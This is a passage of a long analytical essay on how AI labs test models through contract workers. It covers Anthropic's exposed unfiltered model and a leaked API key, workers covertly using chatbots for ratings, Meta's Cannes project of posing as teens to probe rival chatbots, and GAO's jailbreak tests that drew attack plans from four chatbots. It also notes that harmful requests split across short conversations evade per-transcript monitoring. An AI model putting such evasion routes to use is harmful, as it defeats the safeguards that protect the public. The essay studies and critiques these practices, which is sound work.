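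Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red teaming, leaving 62 unexplained. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had a harmless or a harmful purpose.

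Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. Most of the conversations were short, and it believed someone building a biological weapon would need a model's help repeatedly over several weeks.

The argument has some weak points. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, although Anthropic thought a red-teaming job would give an attacker good cover. If one of the 378 had belonged to an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it. Short conversations don't rule out an attacker either, because 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average about 2,660 each, and a worker could have spread requests for help across many short conversations over many weeks. Anthropic makes a similar point elsewhere in the same document to justify keeping customers' data for 30 days. As ai.rud.is summarises it, the steps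 towards a biological weapon may each look harmless and become suspicious only when someone reads them together. A review that flags transcripts one at a time could miss such a series.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that help has to be sustained, because one good answer could make a large difference to someone stuck on a single problem.

None of this is evidence that anyone exploited the gap, and very few people try to build such weapons. Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, but more because attackers are rare than because the search was thorough.

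#### The revised rating

The gap still existed in February 2026, when Anthropic rated the danger "very low" in its first Risk Report. Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised the rating to "low". According to ai.rud.is, this correction applies to known types of chemical and biological weapon. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behaviour separately.

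Anthropic wrote that the discovery had increased its estimate of the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". This matters more than the change of label. The February rating was wrong because nobody had thought to include the platforms, so assessing the included systems more carefully would not have corrected it. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered only the section on misalignment, so it did not check the contractor platforms.

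### The tip of April 2026

The outside tip concerned a few contract workers at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and grade AI training material. The workers had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a model directly. They used the key to run Anthropic's models for purposes outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was running without the biological filters.

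Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two of them. The workers did not obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or any customer data. thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. thezvi was more concerned that the workers might have used the model's answers to train another one.

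Anthropic's monitoring had not flagged the access and, as far as the company's account shows, neither had the vendors. Anthropic depended on someone who knew about the access and was willing to report it. Contract workers are well placed to notice such access because they use the platforms all day and talk to each other about them.

### Who did the work?

A lab that pays for human judgements cannot easily tell who made them. The vendor may pass part of a job to a subcontractor in another country to meet a deadline, and the lab will receive the same kind of spreadsheet as before. A worker who has passed an identity check may lend or sell their account to somebody who hasn't. Several people with different skills, in a household or a small office, may also take turns on one account, and the lab will still see one account number and a steady flow of completed tasks.

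The worker may also hand the task to a chatbot. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI to Train AI* (2026) describes this problem on OpenAI's projects, based on documents and interviews obtained by the news site 404 Media. The workers were supposed to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Vendors barred them from using AI, and two of the three workers who spoke to 404 Media said people had been removed for doing so. One of them said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but nobody has published a count of those caught.

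These workers mainly produced training feedback, not safety evaluations, but some of their tasks were similar to safety evaluations. On a project code-named Lily, workers checked whether ChatGPT was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with or flatter users, and whether its replies encouraged people to think of it as human. Individual projects could involve more than 10,000 workers.

The methods for catching offenders were crude. Under the instructions, reviewers could not use AI-detection software, because it was unreliable, or use AI themselves, including translation tools and the grammar checker Grammarly. They had to look for repetitive wording, suspiciously quick work and too many dashes, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They also had to keep their reasons from suspects so that cheats could not learn what to avoid.

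This secrecy makes sense against a determined cheat, but an honest worker who writes stiff, repetitive English may look just as suspicious and cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The lab cannot tell how many of the workers its vendors removed were really using AI, or how many workers who used it remain.

#### An invented safety score

In a hypothetical example, a lab collects 1,000 replies from a new model, of which 100 are harmful. It pays contract workers to find the harmful ones and will postpone the release if they find more than 80. A careful human recognises 90 of them, but a chatbot that some workers secretly use recognises only 50. For simplicity, neither marks a harmless reply as harmful.

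If the chatbot makes a share *s* of the judgements, the number of harmful replies the lab can expect to hear about is

90(1 − *s*) + 50*s* = 90 − 40*s*

If the workers don't secretly use AI, they report 90 and the lab postpones the release. If the chatbot makes 30% of the judgements, they report 78 and the lab releases the same model.

Labs commonly check for bad work by having two people judge the same reply and comparing their answers. Suppose two humans make their mistakes independently, while the chatbot gives every worker who consults it the same answer about a given reply. The table shows how often two workers would then agree about a harmful reply.

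| Share of judgements made by the chatbot | Harmful replies reported, out of 100 | How often two workers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 82% |
| 30% | 78 | 70% |
| 80% | 58 | 83% |
| 100% | 50 | 100% |

At a share of 30%, the lab would see from the fall in agreement that something was wrong. Above about 78%, the workers agree more often than careful humans do, even though they miss more than 40 of the 100 harmful replies. A lab that relied on agreement alone would think the work had improved.

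An overcautious chatbot could cause the opposite error by marking harmless replies as harmful, and the lab might then train its model to refuse reasonable requests. The worst case for a safety evaluation is probably a worker who consults the model being tested, since that model may not recognise harm in the kind of reply it tends to write. The lab can detect many of these errors by mixing in replies whose correct rating it already knows, if it includes enough of them and the workers cannot tell which they are.

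### What workers are not told

A contract worker usually sees a task on a screen, a set of instructions and a rate of pay. The project may have a code name, such as Lily, which lets the vendor's staff discuss the job without naming the client. The workers who described OpenAI's projects to 404 Media did so anonymously because they were not allowed to speak to the press. Vendors normally impose such rules through a non-disclosure agreement, which can even forbid workers from revealing that the project exists.

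Workers often know as little about the purpose of a task as they do about the client. Asking a chatbot how to make a weapon might be part of a safety evaluation, an attempt to produce training material, or a comparison with a competitor's product, and the task can look the same in all three cases. The purpose can matter to a worker's conscience, as it did for some Covalen workers who were uneasy about testing other companies' chatbots for Meta. Not knowing it can also make the test worse, because a worker who doesn't know what the lab is worried about may record a dangerous reply as a minor oddity.

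Workers seldom learn what happens to their results. Someone who reports a serious fault may never hear whether the lab fixed it or judged it harmless, or whether the report got lost between the subcontractor and the vendor. If this happened a few times, many people would stop writing long explanations.

Workers may also face legal risks that nobody has told them about. A worker who sends forbidden requests through a personal account can break the chatbot's terms of use and lose the account. Getting a chatbot to produce certain images is more serious, because possessing them is a crime in many countries and good intentions may be no defence. Workers may have only an instruction sheet to guide them on questions that a lab can take to its lawyers.

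#### Reasons for keeping workers in the dark

Labs have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A project can reveal a product months before its release. Workers who know which company made a model may rate its answers according to what they think of the company, so hiding the name can make their ratings fairer. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. On Project Lily, workers read real people's conversations, which can include personal information, so a promise of confidentiality also protects those users.

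Security is another reason. If attackers could have gained access to an unfiltered model by taking a red-teaming job, as Anthropic believes was possible, an accurate advertisement for the job would have shown them where to apply. Vendors also don't want competitors to approach their clients or recruit their best workers, and a client's contract may forbid them to name the client.

Most of these reasons support withholding only the client's name or technical details. A vendor can tell workers that a task involves descriptions of torture or carries a legal risk, and whom to contact if something seems wrong, without revealing whose model it is.

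### Disturbing material and the right to refuse

Someone has to read a model's output to test whether it produces violent or abusive material. There is no standard practice for warning workers about this material. Some task designers describe it clearly in advance and ask for consent, while others add a line to the instructions or leave the warning to the platform.

The best-known case is from before ChatGPT's release. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter against such text. The workers were employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm, and took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI told TIME that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care. Sama's budget for this depended on its contract with OpenAI.

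Sama also began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of which were illegal in the United States. OpenAI said it had never wanted the illegal images and that there had been a miscommunication. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories in additional instructions after the work began. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Four years later, Anthropic also blamed a misunderstanding with its vendor, but in Sama's case workers had to look at the resulting images.

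A vendor may tell its workers that they can skip any task they find upsetting. This helps them less if they are paid only for completed tasks, or if the platform gives more work to people who skip fewer. An employee with a fixed wage can refuse tasks more easily than a freelancer, although the vendor may have no other work to give them. Workers normally have to raise concerns with a team leader at the vendor, which has a contract to protect and may not pass the concerns on to the lab.

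### Whether whistleblower law reaches contract workers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI models from dismissal and other reprisals. It covers people who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. The largest developers must also provide a way to report these concerns anonymously inside the company.

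The law defines a "covered employee" as an employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of a lab's own staff. A contract worker on a vendor's payroll would first have to persuade a court that the lab was also their employer. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. California's general whistleblower law may protect a vendor's employees when they report a breach of the law, but it usually doesn't cover freelancers.

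The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 is much broader. It covers the self-employed and people who work under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, a group that includes most contract workers in this field. It forbids reprisals, including cancelling a contract for services early, which is how a vendor would normally get rid of a freelancer. A non-disclosure agreement cannot remove these rights. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act.

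The directive protects only reports about breaches of particular areas of EU law, such as product safety and data protection, so a worker who merely finds a project distasteful has no claim under it. The worker must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. That is hard to judge for somebody who knows only a code name and a batch of tasks, although a regulator could ask the vendor for more details. It is also less clear what protection the directive offers a worker in Manila or Nairobi whose vendor has an office in Dublin.

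A contract worker in California who noticed an unfiltered model on a feedback platform would therefore have weaker protection than one doing the same job in France. Neither is likely to know this, and a broad non-disclosure agreement may lead both to keep quiet.

### When vendors leak

Vendors ask workers to keep labs' secrets, but the vendors' own systems have exposed many of them. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large data-labelling vendor, had left thousands of pages about its clients' projects in Google documents that anyone with the link could open. They included material from projects for Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and manuals that Google had marked confidential. Other files listed workers' names and private email addresses, and some recorded which workers Scale suspected of cheating. Scale disabled public sharing of documents and said it was investigating. It had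 used code names for its projects, but several workers had found the clients easy to guess, and one presentation carried Google's logo.

The access that labs give their testers can also be valuable to thieves. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) reports that thieves used the evaluator's key to run AI models. A later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data.

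The most serious case so far involved Mercor, a vendor that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training material for several leading labs. In March 2026 attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that many firms use to connect their software to AI models. At the end of the month Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. A hacking group claimed to have Mercor's data and released a sample. TechCrunch examined the sample, which contained internal messages and videos that appeared to show contract workers talking to Mercor's AI systems.

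The labs worried mainly about what the stolen files might reveal about their methods. A competitor that knew which questions a lab was asking experts, and how it wanted them to grade the answers, could copy work that had cost a lot of money. WIRED reported in early April that Meta had paused all its projects with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects but was investigating whether the attackers had obtained its training data, and said that the breach did not affect its users. Both labs had to rely on Mercor to find out what the attackers had taken, and the fault had begun in a program that Mercor had not written.

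Contract workers on Meta's projects also lost money during the pause, because they could not log hours until work resumed. Mercor did not tell them exactly why the work had stopped. On one project, a team leader wrote only that the firm was reassessing the project's scope.

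## Testing a rival's chatbot without telling its maker

Hundreds of contract workers on a Meta project called Cannes posed as teenagers and questioned OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The workers knew which companies' chatbots they were testing, but the companies were unaware of the tests. WIRED revealed the project at the end of June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, the magazine relied on internal documents and five people who knew about the work.

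### Project Cannes

The Dublin staffing firm Covalen ran Cannes for Meta. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that workers used throwaway email addresses to open accounts for fictitious people under 18. They sent the chatbots prompts and pictures meant to draw out answers that the safeguards should block, then copied the replies into spreadsheets. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, adds that the workers wrote in French, Spanish and other languages as well as English.

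One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still running on 21 April 2026. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds dealt with suicide and self-harm, hundreds more with eating disorders, and at least 239 with sex or romance. Others involved drugs, profanity or racial slurs. Many of the prompts were written as if by a child in crisis.

Very little is public about how the chatbots answered. ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors, discuss drugs and sex* mentions one reply, in which a chatbot refused to tell a supposed high-school student where to get a drug. Without the other replies, nobody outside the project can tell whether Cannes produced evidence of serious faults or mostly refusals.

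Meta called the work "a responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make chatbots safe and suitable for a user's age. It also said it does not use tests of competitors to train its own models. Covalen did not respond to WIRED, but one of its internal documents described the project as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" that supplied data for "model comparison and compliance". The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* points out that the documents WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the replies.

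The table gives the tested companies' responses and the terms of service relevant to the project. The summaries of the terms come from The Next Web and Ticong's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (2026).

| Company | What its terms restrict | Its response in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unsolicited safety testing; getting around safeguards; using outputs to build competing models | Was looking into the matter and declined further comment |
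| Google | Getting around safety filters; misleading activity | Had not approved the tests, did not know their purpose and could not tell from the available information whether they broke its terms |
| Character.AI | Misrepresented personas; evading technical measures; harmful or illegal content | Said the tests broke its terms |

The Next Web concludes that all three companies forbid this kind of testing. Google was more cautious about its own terms, and had some reason to be, because asking a question that a filter should catch is different from tricking the filter. Google would need to see the prompts to know which the workers had done. Google also said that Gemini responded in line with its policies when the company ran its own checks.

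### How standard was the practice?

Labs test each other's products. Business Insider reported in 2025 that contract workers on Google's Bard, Gemini's predecessor, had compared its answers with ChatGPT's and rewritten Bard's to match or beat them. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's developer access to Claude for breaking its terms. OpenAI had used the access partly to check how Claude handled sensitive subjects, including self-harm. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and both companies called such comparisons standard in the industry.

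Neither of those cases involved invented children. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, read a sample of the Cannes prompts and said that a long project using fake child accounts fell outside the usual meaning of industry-standard evaluation. In her view, such work falls into a "governance gray zone" in which companies can use safety as an excuse for anticompetitive behaviour. Her first point is convincing, and it means Meta's defence is only half right, because comparing chatbots is common but using fake child accounts to do it is not. Whether Meta acted anticompetitively depends on what it did with the replies, which remains unknown.

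Meta's denial about training also leaves other uses open. Ticong notes that a company could study a rival's answers to shape its internal rules or to check compliance. Meta had a particular need for both. A leaked document had shown that its guidelines once allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI and child safety that covered Meta, OpenAI and Google. A company in that position would want to know whether its chatbot was worse than its rivals'.

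Meta could use the same spreadsheet to improve its own safeguards and to find its competitors' weaknesses. It could therefore have been making chatbots safer while also using safety as a cover to gather information about its rivals, although The Next Web says only one of these can be true.

### What goes wrong when the tested company is unaware

The most direct harm is that faults may never reach the firm that can fix them. If 1% of the 45,000 prompts drew a harmful answer, Meta would have had 450 examples that the three companies able to fix the faults had not seen. The companies had heard nothing from Meta when WIRED's report appeared, ten months after that round ended. Meta had no commercial reason to help its rivals, and reporting faults to OpenAI would also have meant admitting to testing that OpenAI's terms forbid. Meanwhile, teenagers kept using the products. In a survey by the British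 organisation Internet Matters, cited by The Decoder, 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots.

#### False distress signals

Many chatbot makers look for signs that a user is in danger. Depending on the company, a worrying message may bring up a helpline number, send the conversation to a human reviewer or alert a parent. The Irish Times' *Meta to alert parents if teens ask AI chat bots about suicide* (2026) reports that Meta itself was introducing parental alerts. A tester posing as a teenager can trigger many of the same responses as a real teenager.

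Cannes was tiny compared with the traffic on a large service. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A few thousand false cases would hardly change that figure.

Human reviewers have much less capacity. Suppose a smaller company's staff can read 500 urgent conversations a day and normally receive 450. If testers add 200 false ones, 150 of the 650 will have to wait. If the staff read them in random order, about 104 of those 150 will be from real users. There is no evidence that Cannes delayed help to anyone, but the tested companies could hardly have checked at the time, because they did not know which accounts were fake.

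Covalen did know, as another spreadsheet listed the invented profiles with their names, email addresses, passwords and dates of birth. Meta could have sent the three companies this list, without the passwords, at the end of each round so that they could discard the false cases. This would have made it harder to surprise the companies again, but would not have affected the finished round.

#### The workers' position

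Ticong quotes a former worker who had seen "a lot of things I wish I hadn't" on the project. Others worried Meta was quietly taking data from its rivals. Some feared they might be generating or keeping child abuse material. 爱范儿 reports that workers expected the project to get them into trouble.

Two lawyers who specialise in online speech reviewed examples for WIRED and said the material did not amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or to illegal obscenity. That should reassure the workers, but the lawyers saw only examples, and they gave their opinion because WIRED asked, after the work was done. Testers also cannot control a chatbot's replies, so a lawful prompt could still leave an unlawful reply in a spreadsheet.

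To open an account, a worker has to accept the terms of service, and an invented 15-year-old cannot be held responsible for breaching them. The worker accepted the terms, Covalen gave the instructions and Meta ordered the work. 爱范儿 remarks that in an arrangement like this, each party can say it was responsible for only a small part.

#### Weaker results

An undercover tester sees only the chatbot's replies, so it cannot tell which safeguard blocked a request, whether the company had recognised the user as a minor, or whether the model was replaced during the test. Character.AI, for example, has barred under-18s from open-ended chat since late 2025, so an account with the same invented age under 18 would have had access to quite different products in August 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI's hired red teams can see more because their testing interface shows the stage at which the safeguards blocked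 a request.

### Why some tests need surprise

A company that knows a test is coming can prepare for it. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers, with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation. That version came second, and the publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured the cars' emissions on the road. A chatbot maker that knew about a test could do something similar with less effort by tightening its filters for a month. Even a company with no wish to cheat would be tempted to give the test accounts extra attention.

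Testers may also need a false identity to keep a test secret, because a chatbot should treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult researcher. In some published tests, as in Cannes, testers have posed as teenagers. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) describes an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They ran hundreds of tests with simulated teenagers on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025, and eight of the chatbots gave practical help with planning violence.

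That investigation also covered Meta's chatbot. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Meta AI assisted in 97% of responses, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. Parents could use these figures to choose a product, and the companies could respond to them. An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined how ChatGPT responded to supposed 13-year-olds. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported on it in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* in August 2025, the month the large Cannes round ended. The test's subjects overlapped heavily with those of Cannes, but the public and OpenAI learned the results.

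### A government test under false names

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security or the economy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four products gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

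*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method most fully. Investigators used individual subscriber accounts in the names of invented people with limited knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned two products to a scenario about an explosive device and two to a scenario about the electrical grid. They first tried prepared prompts based on published research, which failed on every product. They then improvised, and common techniques for getting around safeguards worked on all four.

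GAO had decided beforehand to end each test as soon as the product gave potentially workable information, or after 24 working hours without any. Each product gave such information in less than 12 hours. A bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electricity companies checked the results, and investigators visited some of the suggested locations. They built no device and could not verify every step. GAO noted that the information was not new, but said the products had assembled in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months.

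#### How the companies found out

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO did not publish the prompts or the details of the attacks. GAO discussed the work with the companies and printed a statement from each in its report. All four said their products had improved since the tests.

OpenAI used the opportunity to review 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or just under 1%, did not meet its current policy. Brinsa objects that a plan can build up over a conversation even if almost every answer looks acceptable by itself. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to Anthropic's search of its contract workers' transcripts for signs of weapons work. But OpenAI and GAO could at least argue about the same conversations, while OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had no chance to do that with Cannes before a journalist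 contacted them.

GAO's results are a weak basis for comparing the products. The investigators tested each product once, in one scenario, and a single successful attempt shows that a safeguard can fail but not how often it does. The report also calls the products Platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which product produced which plan. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, pointed out that the investigators had used paid American accounts, to which it applies its own moderation policies.

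The secrecy also made some events hard to interpret. After the tests, one company suspended an investigator's account and two others deleted parts of the conversations. GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors had caused the deletions. GAO tested in spring, dated its report 16 October and released it a month later. The delay gave the companies time to make repairs, but the products had already changed by the time users learned of the results.

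### Two rivals that agreed to be tested

Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 27 August 2025 that each had run its own safety tests on the other's public models. They tested for sycophancy, willingness to help with misuse and attempts at self-preservation, among other things. They published the findings in separate posts, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* summarises.

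Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as its own models, or better aligned. It reported concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models generally followed the order of priority among their instructions but did less well at resisting attempts to bypass their trained-in safeguards. Each lab could respond to the unflattering findings the other published.

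The agreement also allowed a test that Meta could not have run, in which both labs relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. This helped the testers study the models themselves, but a teenager uses the finished product with its filters on. Because the two kinds of test measure different things, a consensual test of the model cannot simply replace a covert test of the product, or vice versa.

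Testing with the maker's consent has drawbacks too. A lab can refuse, set conditions or choose which models to offer, and it knows that a report is coming. By the time the two labs published, both had released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both said these had improved. Readers had to rely on each lab's own claim, because the other lab had not tested the newer model.

### Protection for testers who act in good faith

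A company can use terms of service that forbid unsolicited testing to stop people from abusing or copying its product. If it applies the terms literally, it can also decide who may test the product and criticize it. A researcher who finds a serious fault may have to break the terms to demonstrate it, and may then lose their account or face a lawsuit.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close their accounts for that testing. Automatic systems might still suspend a tester by mistake, so they also suggest a fair appeals process. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that a company couldn't give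 access only to people it expected to judge it favourably.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and company programmes that accept reports about a wide range of problems, not just conventional security bugs. It also proposed a central service to pass each report to every maker it might affect. A trick that defeats one model often works on others, so telling a single company may leave the rest exposed. Cannes could have been unusually useful to such a service because the project questioned three chatbots on the same subjects.

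Some researchers already work in a similar way. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data, including people's contact details. OpenAI had not commissioned the work. The researchers told the company on 30 August and waited 90 days, a common period in computer security, before publishing.

An attacker could claim to be a researcher. GAO's investigators showed that a false identity can easily get past a chatbot, and a company's staff may be little better at spotting one in an email. Protecting only testers who report the flaws they find reduces this risk, since most attackers would rather keep flaws secret. But someone could exploit a flaw for weeks and then report it, so a company would need to look at how the tester behaved before the report arrived. The company's promise of protection would also bind only the company, so prosecutors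 and other injured parties could still act against the tester.

Rivals are a harder case. Longpre and colleagues meant their conditions for independent researchers, and Cannes would fail them anyway because Meta reported nothing to the companies. But suppose Meta had sent each company its chatbot's faulty replies. Few independent groups could pay hundreds of people to test chatbots in several languages, and a fault Meta finds in ChatGPT is as dangerous to a child as one a university finds. However, a competitor may be testing mainly to copy a product or embarrass its maker. Protecting a rival only if it reports what it finds and accepts limits on its own use of the replies would keep most of the benefit.

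### Which covert tests are defensible

| Test | Identity used | Scale | What the tested company learned | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannes | Invented under-18s | More than 45,000 prompts in one round | Nothing until WIRED's report | Meta, when the press asked |
| GAO | Invented adults with little AI knowledge | Four tests, one per product | Discussed the tests and replied in the report | GAO, to Congress and the public |
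| CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Simulated teenagers | Hundreds of tests | Could read the published results | Both organisations |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own | Each lab's own set of tests | Agreed beforehand and saw the results | Both labs |

A covert test is better judged by its purpose, its proportionality, what happens to the findings and who answers for it. The use of false identities does not settle the matter, because GAO and CNN had good reason to use them. A breach of the terms of service does not settle it either, because OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing, as the press describes it, would cover both GAO's and Meta's work on ChatGPT. Advance consent cannot be essential if surprise is sometimes necessary.

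Outsiders cannot easily check a tester's stated purpose. They can more easily judge whether the test would have been worth running if it gave the tester no advantage over the tested company. GAO's testing clearly would have been. For Cannes, it depends on whether the results reached anyone who could protect teenagers, including Meta's own safety staff, and Meta has not shown that they did.

#### How many prompts are enough?

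What counts as a proportionate number of prompts depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who sends 300 prompts has about a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears 1% of the time, by the same calculation as for the break-ins. Someone who only wants to prove that such a fault exists can therefore stop after a few hundred.

Measuring how often the fault appears takes more. If a share *p* of *n* prompts draws a harmful answer, the usual 95% margin of error is about

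1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

To measure a failure rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, a tester needs roughly 1,800 prompts. If Meta divided the 45,000 prompts equally among the three chatbots, each received about 15,000. That is enough to measure the failure rate separately on eight subjects, and the known spreadsheet covers about six. The size of that round is therefore less excessive than it sounds, provided that Meta wanted separate figures for each subject and used them.

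Whether a test is proportionate also depends on what the prompts say. A prompt about a 13-year-old in danger may take up a human reviewer's time, while a request for a rude joke probably will not. The workers also have to read the chatbot's replies. GAO's rule of stopping at the first workable result limited both burdens, but it would have been useless for measuring a rate. A company that needs thousands of prompts can at least send the most alarming ones in small batches and stop when the answer is clear.

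#### After the test

Once a test is over, the tested company can no longer improve its score, so the tester needs a reason other than surprise to withhold the findings. One of Meta's reasons might have been to keep the method secret for later rounds. That could justify a delay of some weeks, but hardly ten months when the test covers how chatbots answer suicidal children. A tester should report anything urgent to the company at once, even if the warning spoils the rest of the round.

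It is easier to have someone answer publicly for a test than to agree on Meta's motives. GAO's Kevin Walsh explained his agency's tests publicly under his own name and responded to a company's claim that most of the responses had been harmless or protective. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," he told FedScoop. Meta's spokesperson defended Cannes in general terms, and nobody from Covalen answered WIRED's questions.

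A lab that wants to test a rival's chatbot without warning could first deposit a dated plan with a university or a government institute. The plan would state the purpose, the number of prompts and the stopping rule, and name the responsible executive. After testing, the lab would send the rival the plan, the account names and the harmful replies. The rival would have had no chance to prepare, and it would know whom to call.

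## What contracts between labs and vendors settle

A testing contract sets out what the vendor will do, what the lab will supply and who must act if something goes wrong. Irregular was working for four labs when their models reached the internet through its test environment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular did not quote the contracts in their published accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the "misunderstanding" Anthropic described concerned a clause the two firms read differently or a question no clause covered. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests the earlier paperwork left room for doubt.

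### The terms that are public

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. These testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and one excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester can't simply publish its own copy. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report good news, but a vendor that hopes for another contract still has some reason to please its client.

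The excerpts deal with confidentiality and publication. On how tests are run, OpenAI published only a list of subjects, on 4 August 2026, which it promised to review in the following weeks. The list covers how OpenAI identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on scope, and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also covers isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices. The list would make a good outline for a testing contract, but OpenAI did not state the rules or say which subjects its existing contracts already covered.

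On 31 August, Anthropic published rules and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to them. Nine days later, it described them as requirements that partners must meet before such a test. The rules apply in full to hacking evaluations that a partner runs with its own software or test environment. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. It has not explained how the rules fit into its contracts or what happens to a vendor that breaks one.

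Most of the terms that would matter in a dispute remain secret, including limits on liability, insurance, audit rights and deadlines for reporting an incident. Twenty-two members of the US Congress asked about some of the missing details in a letter that Rep. Casar's office (2026) published on 10 August. They asked whether Anthropic had verified its partner's environment and whether it had helped design or review Irregular's logging. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs.

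### Scope and permission

Computer security firms have dealt with many of these questions for decades through penetration testing, in which a client pays testers to attack its systems as a criminal would. SP 800-115, the main guide to the subject from the US standards institute NIST (2008), describes the "rules of engagement" for such a test as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before it starts. The guide places this work in a planning phase, when the parties also set the test's goals and management gives its approval in writing.

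A contract's scope lists the systems a tester may attack and the methods it may use. Authorisation is a separate term, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it. Even a precisely defined scope can include a system that belongs to somebody else. NIST warns, for example, that a tester scanning a client's wireless devices may accidentally scan a neighbour's. An unknown device inside the client's building may also belong to a visitor, so NIST recommends locating it first and being very cautious about probing it.

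#### The Iowa courthouse

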